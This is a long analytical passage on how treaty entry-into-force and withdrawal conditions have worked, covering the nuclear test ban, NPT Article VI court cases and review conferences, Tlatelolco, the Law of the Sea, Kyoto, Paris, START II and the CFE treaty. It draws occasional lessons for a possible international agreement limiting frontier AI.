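Provisional application, which Austria proposed in 1996, is the oldest idea, and willing states could still try it, perhaps for the inspection rules alone. The test ban has no clause allowing it, so the negotiating states, including India, would have to agree to it. A smaller group could make a separate agreement that bound only its own members, but they could normally leave it by simple notice. The American objection of 1996, that inspectors would lack legal force against an uncooperative suspect, is still a good one.

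Amending Article XIV would be cleaner, but the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after entry into force, and even then one party's negative vote would defeat a proposal. The states could negotiate a revised text outside that procedure, but many of the 179 that have ratified would have to go back to their parliaments. Governments unhappy with the inspection rules would also ask to renegotiate them.

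A third option is a short separate protocol in which the ratifying states declare the treaty binding among themselves. The holdouts could not veto it. It would create a permanent legal duty and allow inspections on the territory of any state that joined. The 1967 treaty that created the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone had a similar effect because it let each state waive the entry-into-force conditions for itself, but the test ban contains no such waiver.

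The British objection to a simple count of ratifications applies here too, because only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, could be founding members. A protocol might also weaken the existing monitoring system. Russia, China and the United States all host monitoring stations under the present arrangement, which gives them the same standing as other signatories, and they might be less helpful to an organisation that others had set up without them. The case for a protocol would be stronger if one of the three joined, but a government willing to do that could equally well ratify the treaty itself.

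The ratifying states have shown little interest in any of this. None of the fifteen measures from September 2025 involves provisional application or a change to Article XIV, and the declaration anticipates entry into force "in accordance with" that article.

A more modest proposal addresses the disputed small explosions. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear security agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, so that each could confirm that the others' experiments stayed within the treaty. This needs no ratification and no change to the treaty's text. In 2005 arms-control groups had suggested confidence-building measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. Observers would have to enter some of these countries' most secret sites, and could go only where their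 hosts invited them. But if the three governments cannot agree to this, they are unlikely to agree on a treaty that also allows inspections they have not invited.

### A norm, or restraint for other reasons

Kimball calls the treaty one of the most successful non-proliferation agreements of the nuclear age. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. Since then they have carried out fewer than a dozen, and North Korea conducted six of those. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the treaty as in limbo and says the world has largely observed an informal ban.

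On this view, states stopped testing because they had signed the treaty. Six nuclear-armed states signed in 1996, and none of them has openly tested since. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and all three have tested since then. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that planned to test had a good reason not to sign. India had reportedly authorised tests a few months before the treaty opened for signature.

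Campaigners add that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention imposes an interim legal duty on signatories not to test, at least until they make clear that they do not intend to join. The United States has said it is "not currently pursuing" ratification, which probably does not make that clear, especially since it has not withdrawn its signature. A government that wanted to test could argue otherwise, or could first give notice that it does not intend to join.

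The treaty does not easily explain why the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing, because their last tests were in 1990 and 1992, before the negotiations began. The end of the Cold War and the growing ability to maintain warheads without explosions better explain those decisions. The United States had also conducted 1,030 of the world's 2,056 tests, so it had less to learn from further tests than its rivals did. A general halt preserved its lead, which gives it a selfish reason to want one whether or not the treaty is in force.

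The events of 2025 and 2026 seem to fit this second reading better. After an American president publicly ordered tests, the officials who played down the order or advised against testing discussed what the tests would involve and whether the weapons needed them, not a legal duty. Russia withdrew its ratification, but this changed neither its testing record nor its supply of data.

The treaty probably did more to preserve the halt in testing than to start it. Each major power has reason not to test as long as its rivals don't, but it needs to know that they aren't testing. The monitoring network, which would not exist without the treaty, can detect tests above 500 tonnes. For smaller tests, the powers have only one another's word, and the accusations have been about tests of this size. Entry into force would have added inspections for these cases.

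Floyd warned in Kommersant that a test by one large power would probably lead to others. He runs the organisation and so has reason to stress the danger, but Ryabkov's statement supports him. If Russia's restraint depends on what the United States does, a single American test could end it, and no treaty in force would stop Russia from testing.

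## 1996–2026: The disarmament duty in court and at review conferences

The test ban is not yet in force, so no state can breach it, but the disarmament duty in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. A state that thinks a nuclear power has neglected this duty can try to sue it. The International Court of Justice has dealt with the article twice. In 1996 it read the duty broadly in a non-binding advisory opinion, and in 2016 it dismissed three lawsuits without deciding whether any state had breached the duty.

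### What the Court said in 1996

The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the judges agreed to answer by thirteen votes to one. They split evenly on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote left that question open. All fourteen judges agreed on the disarmament duty, though the General Assembly's question had not mentioned disarmament.

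The International Court of Justice (1996) held that states must negotiate in good faith on every aspect of nuclear disarmament, and that they must also "bring to a conclusion" those talks. It reasoned that Article VI goes beyond an obligation of conduct, or a duty to try, because it requires states to achieve a precise result, disarmament, through negotiation.

On this reading, decades without a disarmament treaty are themselves evidence that something has gone wrong. But no state can conclude a treaty alone, and the Court did not explain who is in breach if one government negotiates seriously and another refuses. It also set no deadline, even for the broader duty.

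*International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, interprets the ruling as covering every state with nuclear weapons. That would include India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. The Court's wording allows this reading because its conclusion does not mention the treaty's parties, but the Court did not say what would bind states outside the treaty.

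### Is good-faith effort enough?

In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and non-proliferation official, defends the narrow reading, under which states need only pursue negotiations. He calls the Court's version "conceptually incoherent" as a standard for judging compliance. This criticism has some force, because a judge can do little with a standard that doesn't show who has failed to meet it. Those who agree with Ford can add that nobody had asked the Court about the disarmament duty.

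Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, defends a broader reading, and Carnegie (2011) hosted a debate between him and Ford. Joyner sees the treaty as a contract with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association's critical review of his book accepts his point that disarmament was introduced only when non-nuclear states joined the talks. If those states accepted the treaty partly in return for disarmament, a reading that never requires the nuclear states to disarm seems wrong. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford called Joyner's argument the best legal case yet for a view Ford himself rejected, and mocked the idea that the three purposes were fixed.

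Some legal scholars rely on the Vienna Convention instead. Under Article 31(3)(a), anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and these agreements need not take any particular form. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have adopted several documents on Article VI by consensus at their review conferences. If these count as agreements on the article's meaning, the promises in them help to define the disarmament duty. But governments often accept conference documents as political statements, without meaning to settle a legal question. The argument could also work against disarmament if a later conference adopted weaker wording.

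Ford's reading fits the text of Article VI better, but even on his view, good faith requires something of states. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the Court said that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change. The two readings therefore differ most when states are negotiating but making no progress. When they are not negotiating at all, a nuclear state may have trouble showing that it has complied under either reading.

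### The Marshall Islands sues nine governments

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed applications at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states. It accused the five recognised by the treaty of breaching Article VI, and the other four of breaching an equivalent duty in customary law. Its complaints against Britain included Britain's renewal of its nuclear forces and its votes against UN resolutions calling for disarmament talks. It asked the Court to order compliance within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations.

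The Court can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance, with some exceptions. The other six had not, and none agreed to appear, so those cases did not proceed.

On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases because no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. It held that a dispute requires evidence that the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands pointed to a speech it had made at a conference in Mexico in February 2014, accusing the nuclear-armed states of failing to meet their legal obligations. The Court found the speech too general to establish a dispute, and Britain had not attended the conference.

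| Respondent | Votes to dismiss for lack of a dispute | Votes against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 9 | 7 |
| Pakistan | 9 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 8, plus the president's casting vote | 8 |

All six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted with the majority against the Marshall Islands in the British case. Judges sit independently of their governments, so these votes prove little, but they did not help the Court's reputation among supporters of disarmament. Several dissenters thought the majority was too formal, since the parties plainly disagreed by the time they argued the case.

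The Marshall Islands could apparently have repaired the defect easily by sending Britain a note setting out its complaint, waiting for a reply and filing again. It did not, and in February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear states also consent and take part. Britain had been the only one of the five that another state could sue at the Court without first asking for its agreement. A separate case in the American courts also failed because the judges held that they could not enforce Article VI directly.

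The lawsuits ended before any court decided whether an undated duty is too vague to enforce. They showed that an applicant needs a respondent that has accepted the court's jurisdiction, and a specific complaint made before suing. An AI agreement with a duty to "work towards" lifting its limits would raise the same difficulties unless its parties accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction in the text and could not withdraw that acceptance later.

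### Thirteen steps, then sixty-four actions

Without a clear date for when Article VI falls due, the next best option is to divide it into steps that can be checked. The parties tried this at the 2000 review conference, which adopted 13 practical steps. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* calls that conference one of the most successful, even though India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons two years before and the US Senate had just rejected the test ban treaty. The steps included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals completely. In 2010 the parties adopted a longer plan with 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament.

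Many items only asked states to continue or intensify something, but it is possible to say what became of the more concrete ones.

| Promise | Year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring the test ban into force | 2000, 2010 | Not done |
| Refrain from test explosions meanwhile | 2000, 2010 | Kept by the five, as far as public evidence can establish |
| Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material, aiming to finish in five years | 2000 | No treaty |
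| Bring the START II arms treaty into force, conclude START III and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | None of the three; the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and Russia then abandoned START II |
| Bring the New START arms treaty into force | 2010 | Done in 2011 |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 2010 | Not held |
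| Report regularly on disarmament | 2000, 2010 | Partly done, without comparable figures from all five |

CIRGOM, a research group at Laval University in Quebec, describes both plans as largely unimplemented, especially on disarmament. The twelve governments of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative were slightly less critical in their *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), accepting that later events had dealt with some actions but calling progress inadequate. Seven of the twelve, including Japan, Germany and Australia, rely on American nuclear protection, so the criticism did not come only from Washington's opponents.

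The most successful item was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons. The two presidents had already signed it when the conference met, so the plan only asked them to finish something they wanted. Promises that needed the consent of a hostile legislature, a rival or a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly failed. More precise wording made the failure easier to see but gave no one a way to compel performance. The twelve governments pointed out that the treaty has no specific mechanism for holding states to their disarmament obligations, and they proposed standard reports with numbers of warheads and missiles that other members could question.

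### Three failed conferences in a row

Only two of the six review conferences since 1995 have agreed on a full outcome, and none has since 2010. In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Neither failure was directly about Article VI, although many members were disappointed with the drafts' disarmament language.

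The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, ended it without submitting the final draft to the members for a decision. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Viet said he had withheld the draft to preserve his neutrality. His decision also meant that neither government had to block it in public.

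By then the text had little left on disarmament. Viet had circulated a first draft early in May and revised it four times, the last at midnight before the final day. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) found that the number of operative paragraphs dropped from 93 to 45 between the versions of 17 and 21 May.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American and Russian arsenals | Negotiate a successor to New START | No mention |
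| Talks among the nuclear states | Urgent disarmament | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Risk of nuclear war | "Agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" | Voluntary measures |
| Promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| The permanent extension of 1995 | Does not imply permanent possession of nuclear weapons | No mention |
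| Reports by the five | Open, interactive sessions in every review cycle | A private session in the next cycle only |

The change in the second row is the most striking because Article VI already requires negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) criticized the nuclear states for refusing to repeat language that already bound them. The final draft still referred to Article VI obligations in general terms, and most members kept the draft's support for the test ban despite American opposition.

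Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. Rauf (2026), a former Canadian delegate and open critic of the nuclear states, reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia objected to the phrase "total elimination" and preferred "ultimate and complete elimination", which sounds further away. He also quotes the American delegation's closing remark that this was "the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

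The conference might well have adopted this text if Washington and Tehran had settled their argument. It is unclear whether adoption would have been better for the non-nuclear states. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, describes widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, though he thinks the failure has weakened the treaty's authority. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* argues more generally that review conferences let states debate disarmament but cannot resolve the debate. When a conference fails, Article VI stays as it was, and a nuclear state that wants no new commitments loses very little. The states hoping for disarmament have to choose between a weak text and none, and then wait until the next conference in 2031.

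### Fewer warheads, but more of them ready for use

The nuclear states have a serious defence because the world has over 80 per cent fewer nuclear warheads than it had in 1986. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks arsenals, estimates that there were about 70,000 that year. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns for abolition but takes its figures from the same researchers, reports in its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* that there were 12,187 at the start of 2026. Much of the reduction followed negotiations between Washington and Moscow of the kind Article VI calls for.

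The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave a similar total of 12,241 for January 2025, which AFP quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Norwegian People's Aid estimated 12,331 for the start of 2025. Because the two series differ slightly, comparing one organization's figure for one year with the other's for a different year would give a misleading trend.

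| Warheads worldwide, Norwegian People's Aid | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available for military use | 9,604 | 9,745 | +141 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,727 | 2,442 | −285 |
| Total | 12,331 | 12,187 | −144 |

The total fell only because Russia and the United States dismantled weapons they had already retired. The number available for use has grown every year since 2017, when it was 9,272. At the 2025 rate of dismantling, the retired stock would run out in less than nine years, and any new warheads would then raise the total. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all enlarged their arsenals in 2025, and in March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers, and Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile. Modernisation need not add warheads, and even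 a shrinking arsenal needs maintenance, but submarines and missiles built now will last for decades.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on schedule in February 2026. The two governments had used its only permitted extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and they negotiated no successor. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that there are no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals for the first time since 1972. He adds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions with each other, and that none of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

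The five nuclear-weapon states could reply that they have made offers. The United States has proposed talks among all five on "strategic stability", meaning ways to lower the risk of war. Russia has proposed keeping to New START's limits for another year. China says that the states with the largest arsenals must reduce first, and that the American proposal is an attempt to shift responsibility. Each can therefore show that it wanted some negotiation and that another state refused. Under a duty to try, that may be enough to avoid a finding of breach, even though no negotiation is taking place.

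The nuclear powers also argue that the world has become too dangerous for disarmament. NATO governments point to Russia's war in Ukraine, and say that American protection keeps allies such as Germany from wanting their own bombs. This is a reasonable policy argument but a weaker interpretation of Article VI, because it adds a condition, a safer world, that the negotiators did not write into the text. The non-aligned states also object to this condition. They gave up nuclear weapons without waiting to feel secure, and see no reason why disarmament, the other half of the bargain, should wait until the nuclear powers feel secure.

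### The states that stopped waiting

In 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and forbids members to host another country's. Nuclear-armed states could join if they agreed to eliminate their arsenals, but its supporters went ahead without them. The negotiators avoided the mistake of the test ban's Annex 2, which requires 44 named states to ratify, by requiring only 50 ratifications from any states. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

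They accepted the opposite weakness, a treaty that no state with nuclear weapons has signed or joined. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Almost all of these states had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Britain's 1996 objection to a test ban that left out the states able to test applies more strongly here.

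Supporters expect the treaty to work by making nuclear weapons less respectable. In IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026), Susi Snyder of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argues for "increasing the stigmatisation" of the weapons. Any such change is hard to measure. The number of usable warheads has risen since the year the treaty was adopted, though there is no reason to think the treaty caused the increase. France's strong opposition suggests that at least one nuclear state regards the treaty as more than a gesture. The effect on American allies may eventually matter more, since a member could not host American bombs. So far, none of the 33 states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons has joined.

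Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons responded to the unkept promise of disarmament by accepting more restrictions themselves, and they stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This made sense because they wanted fewer nuclear weapons in the world rather than permission to build their own. The same approach would not work for countries waiting for release from limits on frontier AI, because a new treaty among themselves would not free them from the old one.

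Other states could instead reconsider their decision to forgo nuclear weapons. At the close of the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers it was "simply wrong" to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises whatever happened to Article VI. Norwegian People's Aid reports growing debate in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons. But all four rely on American protection, and their debates probably stem more from doubts about it and fear of nuclear-armed neighbours than from anger about the lack of disarmament. Most of the countries angriest about Article VI have joined the prohibition treaty.

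## 1967–2016: Conditions that were waived, rewritten or met

The test ban, the disarmament duty and the Korean reactors all disappointed the states that were waiting on them, but failures alone cannot show which feature of a clause caused the trouble. The test ban's list of 44 required ratifications cannot explain why it has not taken effect if treaties with equally strict clauses usually do. The comparison also needs conditions that states met, waived or rewrote, and a rough estimate of how often treaties fail to take effect.

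### How often treaties fail to take effect

The available counts are old. *Limited acceptance of international treaties*, an encyclopedia entry by the Union of International Associations (UIA), reports that 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had entered into force by June 1968, leaving 23 per cent not in force. For inter-American treaties, the figure was 43 of 53 in July 1984, leaving 19 per cent not in force.

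The share of treaties that never took effect must be lower than the share not in force on a single date, because the latter includes recent treaties that may still take effect. For example, the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 were not yet in force in 1968. They entered into force in 1976 and now have 175 and 173 parties.

Current UN records do not give a better rate. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) marks terminated treaties with an asterisk but has no separate mark for those that never entered into force. The 1948 charter for an International Trade Organization has the asterisk, although it never took effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, also on the list, never met its condition either, which was acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the founding territories' trade. A strict count would therefore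 class the main trade treaty of the century as a failure, even though governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) has 45 entries, and the test ban is the only one not in force. The comparison is slightly unfair to the test ban, because treaties attract members once they are in force. But a common kind of condition, a set number of ratifications from any states, can be met quickly. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas needed 60 ratifications and, according to the United Nations, was adopted in June 2023 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

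### What the statistical studies measure

In theory, requiring a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty takes effect can make states more willing to join, because a government can ratify early without fear of being bound while most others stay out. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) compares such rules to a "provision-point mechanism", which works like a fundraising drive that collects no money unless pledges reach a target.

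In the undergraduate paper *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) asked why some treaties have stricter thresholds than others. Diallo classed 74 multilateral treaties by whether they required only a number of ratifications or also required particular states or groups. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a strict threshold, but all six trade agreements did. Nearly all the strict security treaties dealt with nuclear weapons or testing. Diallo concluded that states choose strict thresholds where they fear that others will enjoy the benefits without accepting the burdens. The sample is small and three of the classifications were judgement calls, but the pattern is plausible.

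Comparing the success rates of treaties with and without strict clauses can be misleading. If negotiators put strict clauses in the treaties that are hardest to agree on, those treaties will fail more often even if the clauses do no harm.

Other studies look at individual states' decisions to ratify. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, which covers 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000, Spilker and Koubi found that states were less likely to ratify treaties with demanding legal obligations. Countries whose legislatures must approve treaties by a supermajority also ratified less often. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* likewise found that states were slower to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020 when those treaties imposed strong obligations.

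Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* covers 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily more likely to ratify. The test ban's drafters took their list of 44 from the states that participated in the negotiations. On this evidence, that was a better way to choose states likely to sign than states likely to ratify.

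### Tlatelolco: each state waives for itself

Latin American governments opened their treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone for signature in February 1967 at Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. Mexico wanted it to take effect after a small number of ratifications. Brazil and Argentina, which both had nuclear ambitions, wanted to wait until everyone who could endanger the zone had joined. Article 28 gave each side its preferred rule. By default, the treaty would take effect only when:

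1. every state in the region had ratified it;
2. every outside power with territory in the zone had ratified a protocol applying the treaty there;
3. every nuclear-armed power had ratified a second protocol promising to respect the zone;
4. the members had concluded safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But each signatory had an "imprescriptible right" to waive any or all of these conditions for itself. Mexico did so when it ratified in 1967, and the treaty took effect between Mexico and El Salvador in April 1968. A year later the treaty bound eleven states, the number needed to set up its supervisory agency.

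Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither used the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them. Argentina signed but did not yet ratify. The outside powers were slow to complete their protocols, and France was the last to do so, in 1992. All three South American countries became bound in 1994 by waiving any conditions that remained. Cuba, the last of the region's 33 states to join, ratified in October 2002, more than 35 years after the treaty opened for signature.

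The waiver let the willing states bind themselves and run an institution for a quarter of a century, so the holdouts had a working treaty to join when their politics changed. But it should not be credited with bringing in Brazil and Argentina. Both had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and had agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. In 1992 the members also amended the treaty's inspection rules to meet the concerns of Argentina, Brazil and Chile.

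Mexico could be the first to waive the conditions because it did not want a nuclear bomb and had little fear of a Brazilian one. Pakistan could not as easily have waived the requirement that India ratify the test ban.

A waiver like Article 28's would have the opposite effect in a clause for ending limits on frontier AI. A state that waived the condition for lifting the limits would free itself from them while its rivals were still bound.

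### The Law of the Sea: met, but on terms few industrial states accepted

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would enter into force one year after any 60 states had ratified or acceded, which was an easy condition to meet. The difficulty was Part XI, which covered deep seabed mining and treated the minerals as the common heritage of mankind. It limited production, obliged mining companies to sell their technology, and created an international mining enterprise that member states would help to finance. It also let a future review conference change the rules even for states that had voted against the change. The Reagan administration refused to sign, and most other industrial countries held off ratifying.

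Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993. Almost none of the sixty were industrial states, and Iceland was the main exception. The sixtieth ratification guaranteed that the convention would enter into force a year later, without the countries that had the money and technology for seabed mining.

The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990, and the approaching date made them urgent. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, freed members from financing the enterprise, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the governing council.

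The states could not use the convention's ordinary amendment procedure for the first ten years after entry into force, so they made a separate agreement that would prevail over the convention wherever the two conflicted. Any state that joined the convention afterwards also accepted the agreement. Existing members that signed under a simplified procedure would be bound after a year unless they objected, so many of them did not have to ratify again. Governments applied the new rules provisionally from the day the convention entered into force, and the agreement itself entered into force in July 1996.

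Germany joined the convention in 1994; Japan, France and China in 1996; and Britain and Russia in 1997. By the United Nations count, it had 172 parties in April 2026. The United States, which gained most from the new terms, signed the 1994 agreement but is still not a party to the convention because its Senate has never voted on the agreement.

Developing countries gave up much of what they had won in 1982 to get this settlement. The sacrifice was fairly small, since metal prices had fallen and nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. The convention's easily met threshold for taking effect probably also helped, because it gave both sides a deadline. If the convention had needed American ratification to take effect, the developing states would have had less to bargain with and the industrial states less reason to settle quickly.

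### Kyoto: a threshold that gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Under Article 25, it could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. These thresholds prevented it from taking effect among only a few rich countries, or among countries that emitted too little to matter.

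At the start, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol. It needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. If countries with a share r of those emissions have already refused, another country with share s can block entry into force by itself only if 1 − r − s is less than 0.55. Before anyone had refused, a country therefore needed more than 45 per cent for a veto, and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1 per cent.

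In March 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol, which lowered the blocking share to 8.9 per cent. Russia, with 17.4 per cent, became indispensable because everyone else together had only 46.5 per cent. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short of a veto. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also refused in June 2002, which lowered the blocking share to 6.8 per cent. That would have given Japan a veto, but it had ratified the day before.

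Iceland's ratification met the 55-party condition in May 2002. By the end of that year, after Japan, Canada, Poland and others had joined, the ratifying industrial countries accounted for about 44 per cent of emissions. Their share stayed at about that level for almost two years while Russia considered whether to ratify.

Russia got three things, not all of them in return for its ratification:

- **A generous target.** The 1997 text let Russia emit as much as it had in 1990. Its industry had since collapsed and its emissions were about a third lower, so it expected to have a large surplus of allowances to sell.
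- **Credit for its forests.** In November 2001, at Marrakesh, the other parties raised the amount of carbon absorbed by managed forests that Russia could count each year, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes.
- **Help with trade.** In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and accepted a gradual rise in Russia's low domestic gas prices. President Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility in the trade talks would help with Kyoto.

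No published text links the trade deal to ratification, but the timing and Putin's remark make the link hard to doubt. The surplus allowances were worth less than Russia had hoped because the Americans, the expected buyers of most of them, had left. Russia ratified in November 2004, bringing the total to 61.6 per cent, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, cites this long wait as an example of how solutions to urgent problems can arrive too late.

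A 2012 amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set new limits for 2013 to 2020, but it needed acceptance by 144 parties, three quarters of the total, to take effect. The 144th acceptance came in October 2020, and the amendment took effect on 31 December, the final day of the period it covered.

A threshold based on shares also needs figures that everybody accepts. Article 25 avoided a dispute by using the 1990 emissions that governments had reported by the day they adopted the protocol. More recently, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, considered a threshold for another protocol that combined 20 ratifications with $4.5 million in promised contributions. According to its slides, verifying financial commitments is outside the normal job of a depositary, the office that receives ratifications. A clause that counted each country's share of the world's AI chips would be harder to administer, because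 governments and companies have reasons to hide those numbers.

### Paris: the same numbers, a different base

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept Kyoto's two thresholds for entry into force, 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but measured the percentage against global greenhouse gas emissions. On the official figures, China had about 20.1 per cent and the United States 17.9. Even if both had refused, the remaining 62 per cent could still have brought the agreement into force, so neither country had a veto like Russia's under Kyoto.

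China and the United States ratified the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, before an American election whose winner might have refused to. By 5 October, enough other countries had ratified to meet the conditions for entry into force, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

The better formula is only part of the explanation. Paris only requires countries to try to meet targets they choose themselves. Kyoto's targets were binding, and in July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries. Because the Paris targets were not binding, President Obama could join without asking the Senate. In the final hours in Paris, American lawyers insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets.

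A president who can join an agreement alone can also withdraw from it alone. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the other 194 parties have stayed. Quick entry into force also does not make a treaty effective. In a review of treaty research summarised by Democracy Without Borders, studies of entry into force itself found no effect. The review also raises doubts about treaties outside trade and finance that have no enforcement mechanism, a description that fits Paris.

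### Two treaties tied to other quarrels

START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut American and Russian long-range warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 each and banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996. The Russian parliament had not approved it by 1997, and the original deadline for the cuts was too close to meet, so the two governments signed a protocol extending it. They also signed agreements on which missile defences the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The Russian parliament delayed further, partly in protest at American bombing in Iraq and Kosovo.

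In April 2000 the Russian parliament approved START II, but barred the government from completing ratification until the Senate had also approved the 1997 package. President Clinton never submitted that package, because Republican senators wanted wider missile defences and would have rejected it. The two legislatures had therefore approved different terms. After the United States left the missile-defence treaty in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II. By then Presidents Bush and Putin had already signed a simpler treaty with lower warhead limits, which took effect in 2003.

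The second failure more closely resembles the problem of lifting a restriction. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, with equal totals for NATO and the Soviet bloc. The Soviet bloc soon dissolved, and in November 1999 the 30 parties met in Istanbul and signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc totals with national limits. It would have eased the limits on Russian armoured vehicles near Russia's northern and southern borders and allowed new members, such as the Baltic states, to join. It could take effect only if all 30 parties ratified it.

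At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and close bases in Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia did so. Russia, which ratified in 2004, answered that the treaty did not contain this condition. It left most of its Georgian bases but kept troops in Moldova. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ever approved the adapted treaty.

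The old limits continued to bind Russia while NATO's members waited. They had some reason to think that delay favored them, since they found the 1990 treaty acceptable and Russia wanted relief from it. But after eight years, in December 2007, Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections. In November 2023 it withdrew altogether, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty as well.

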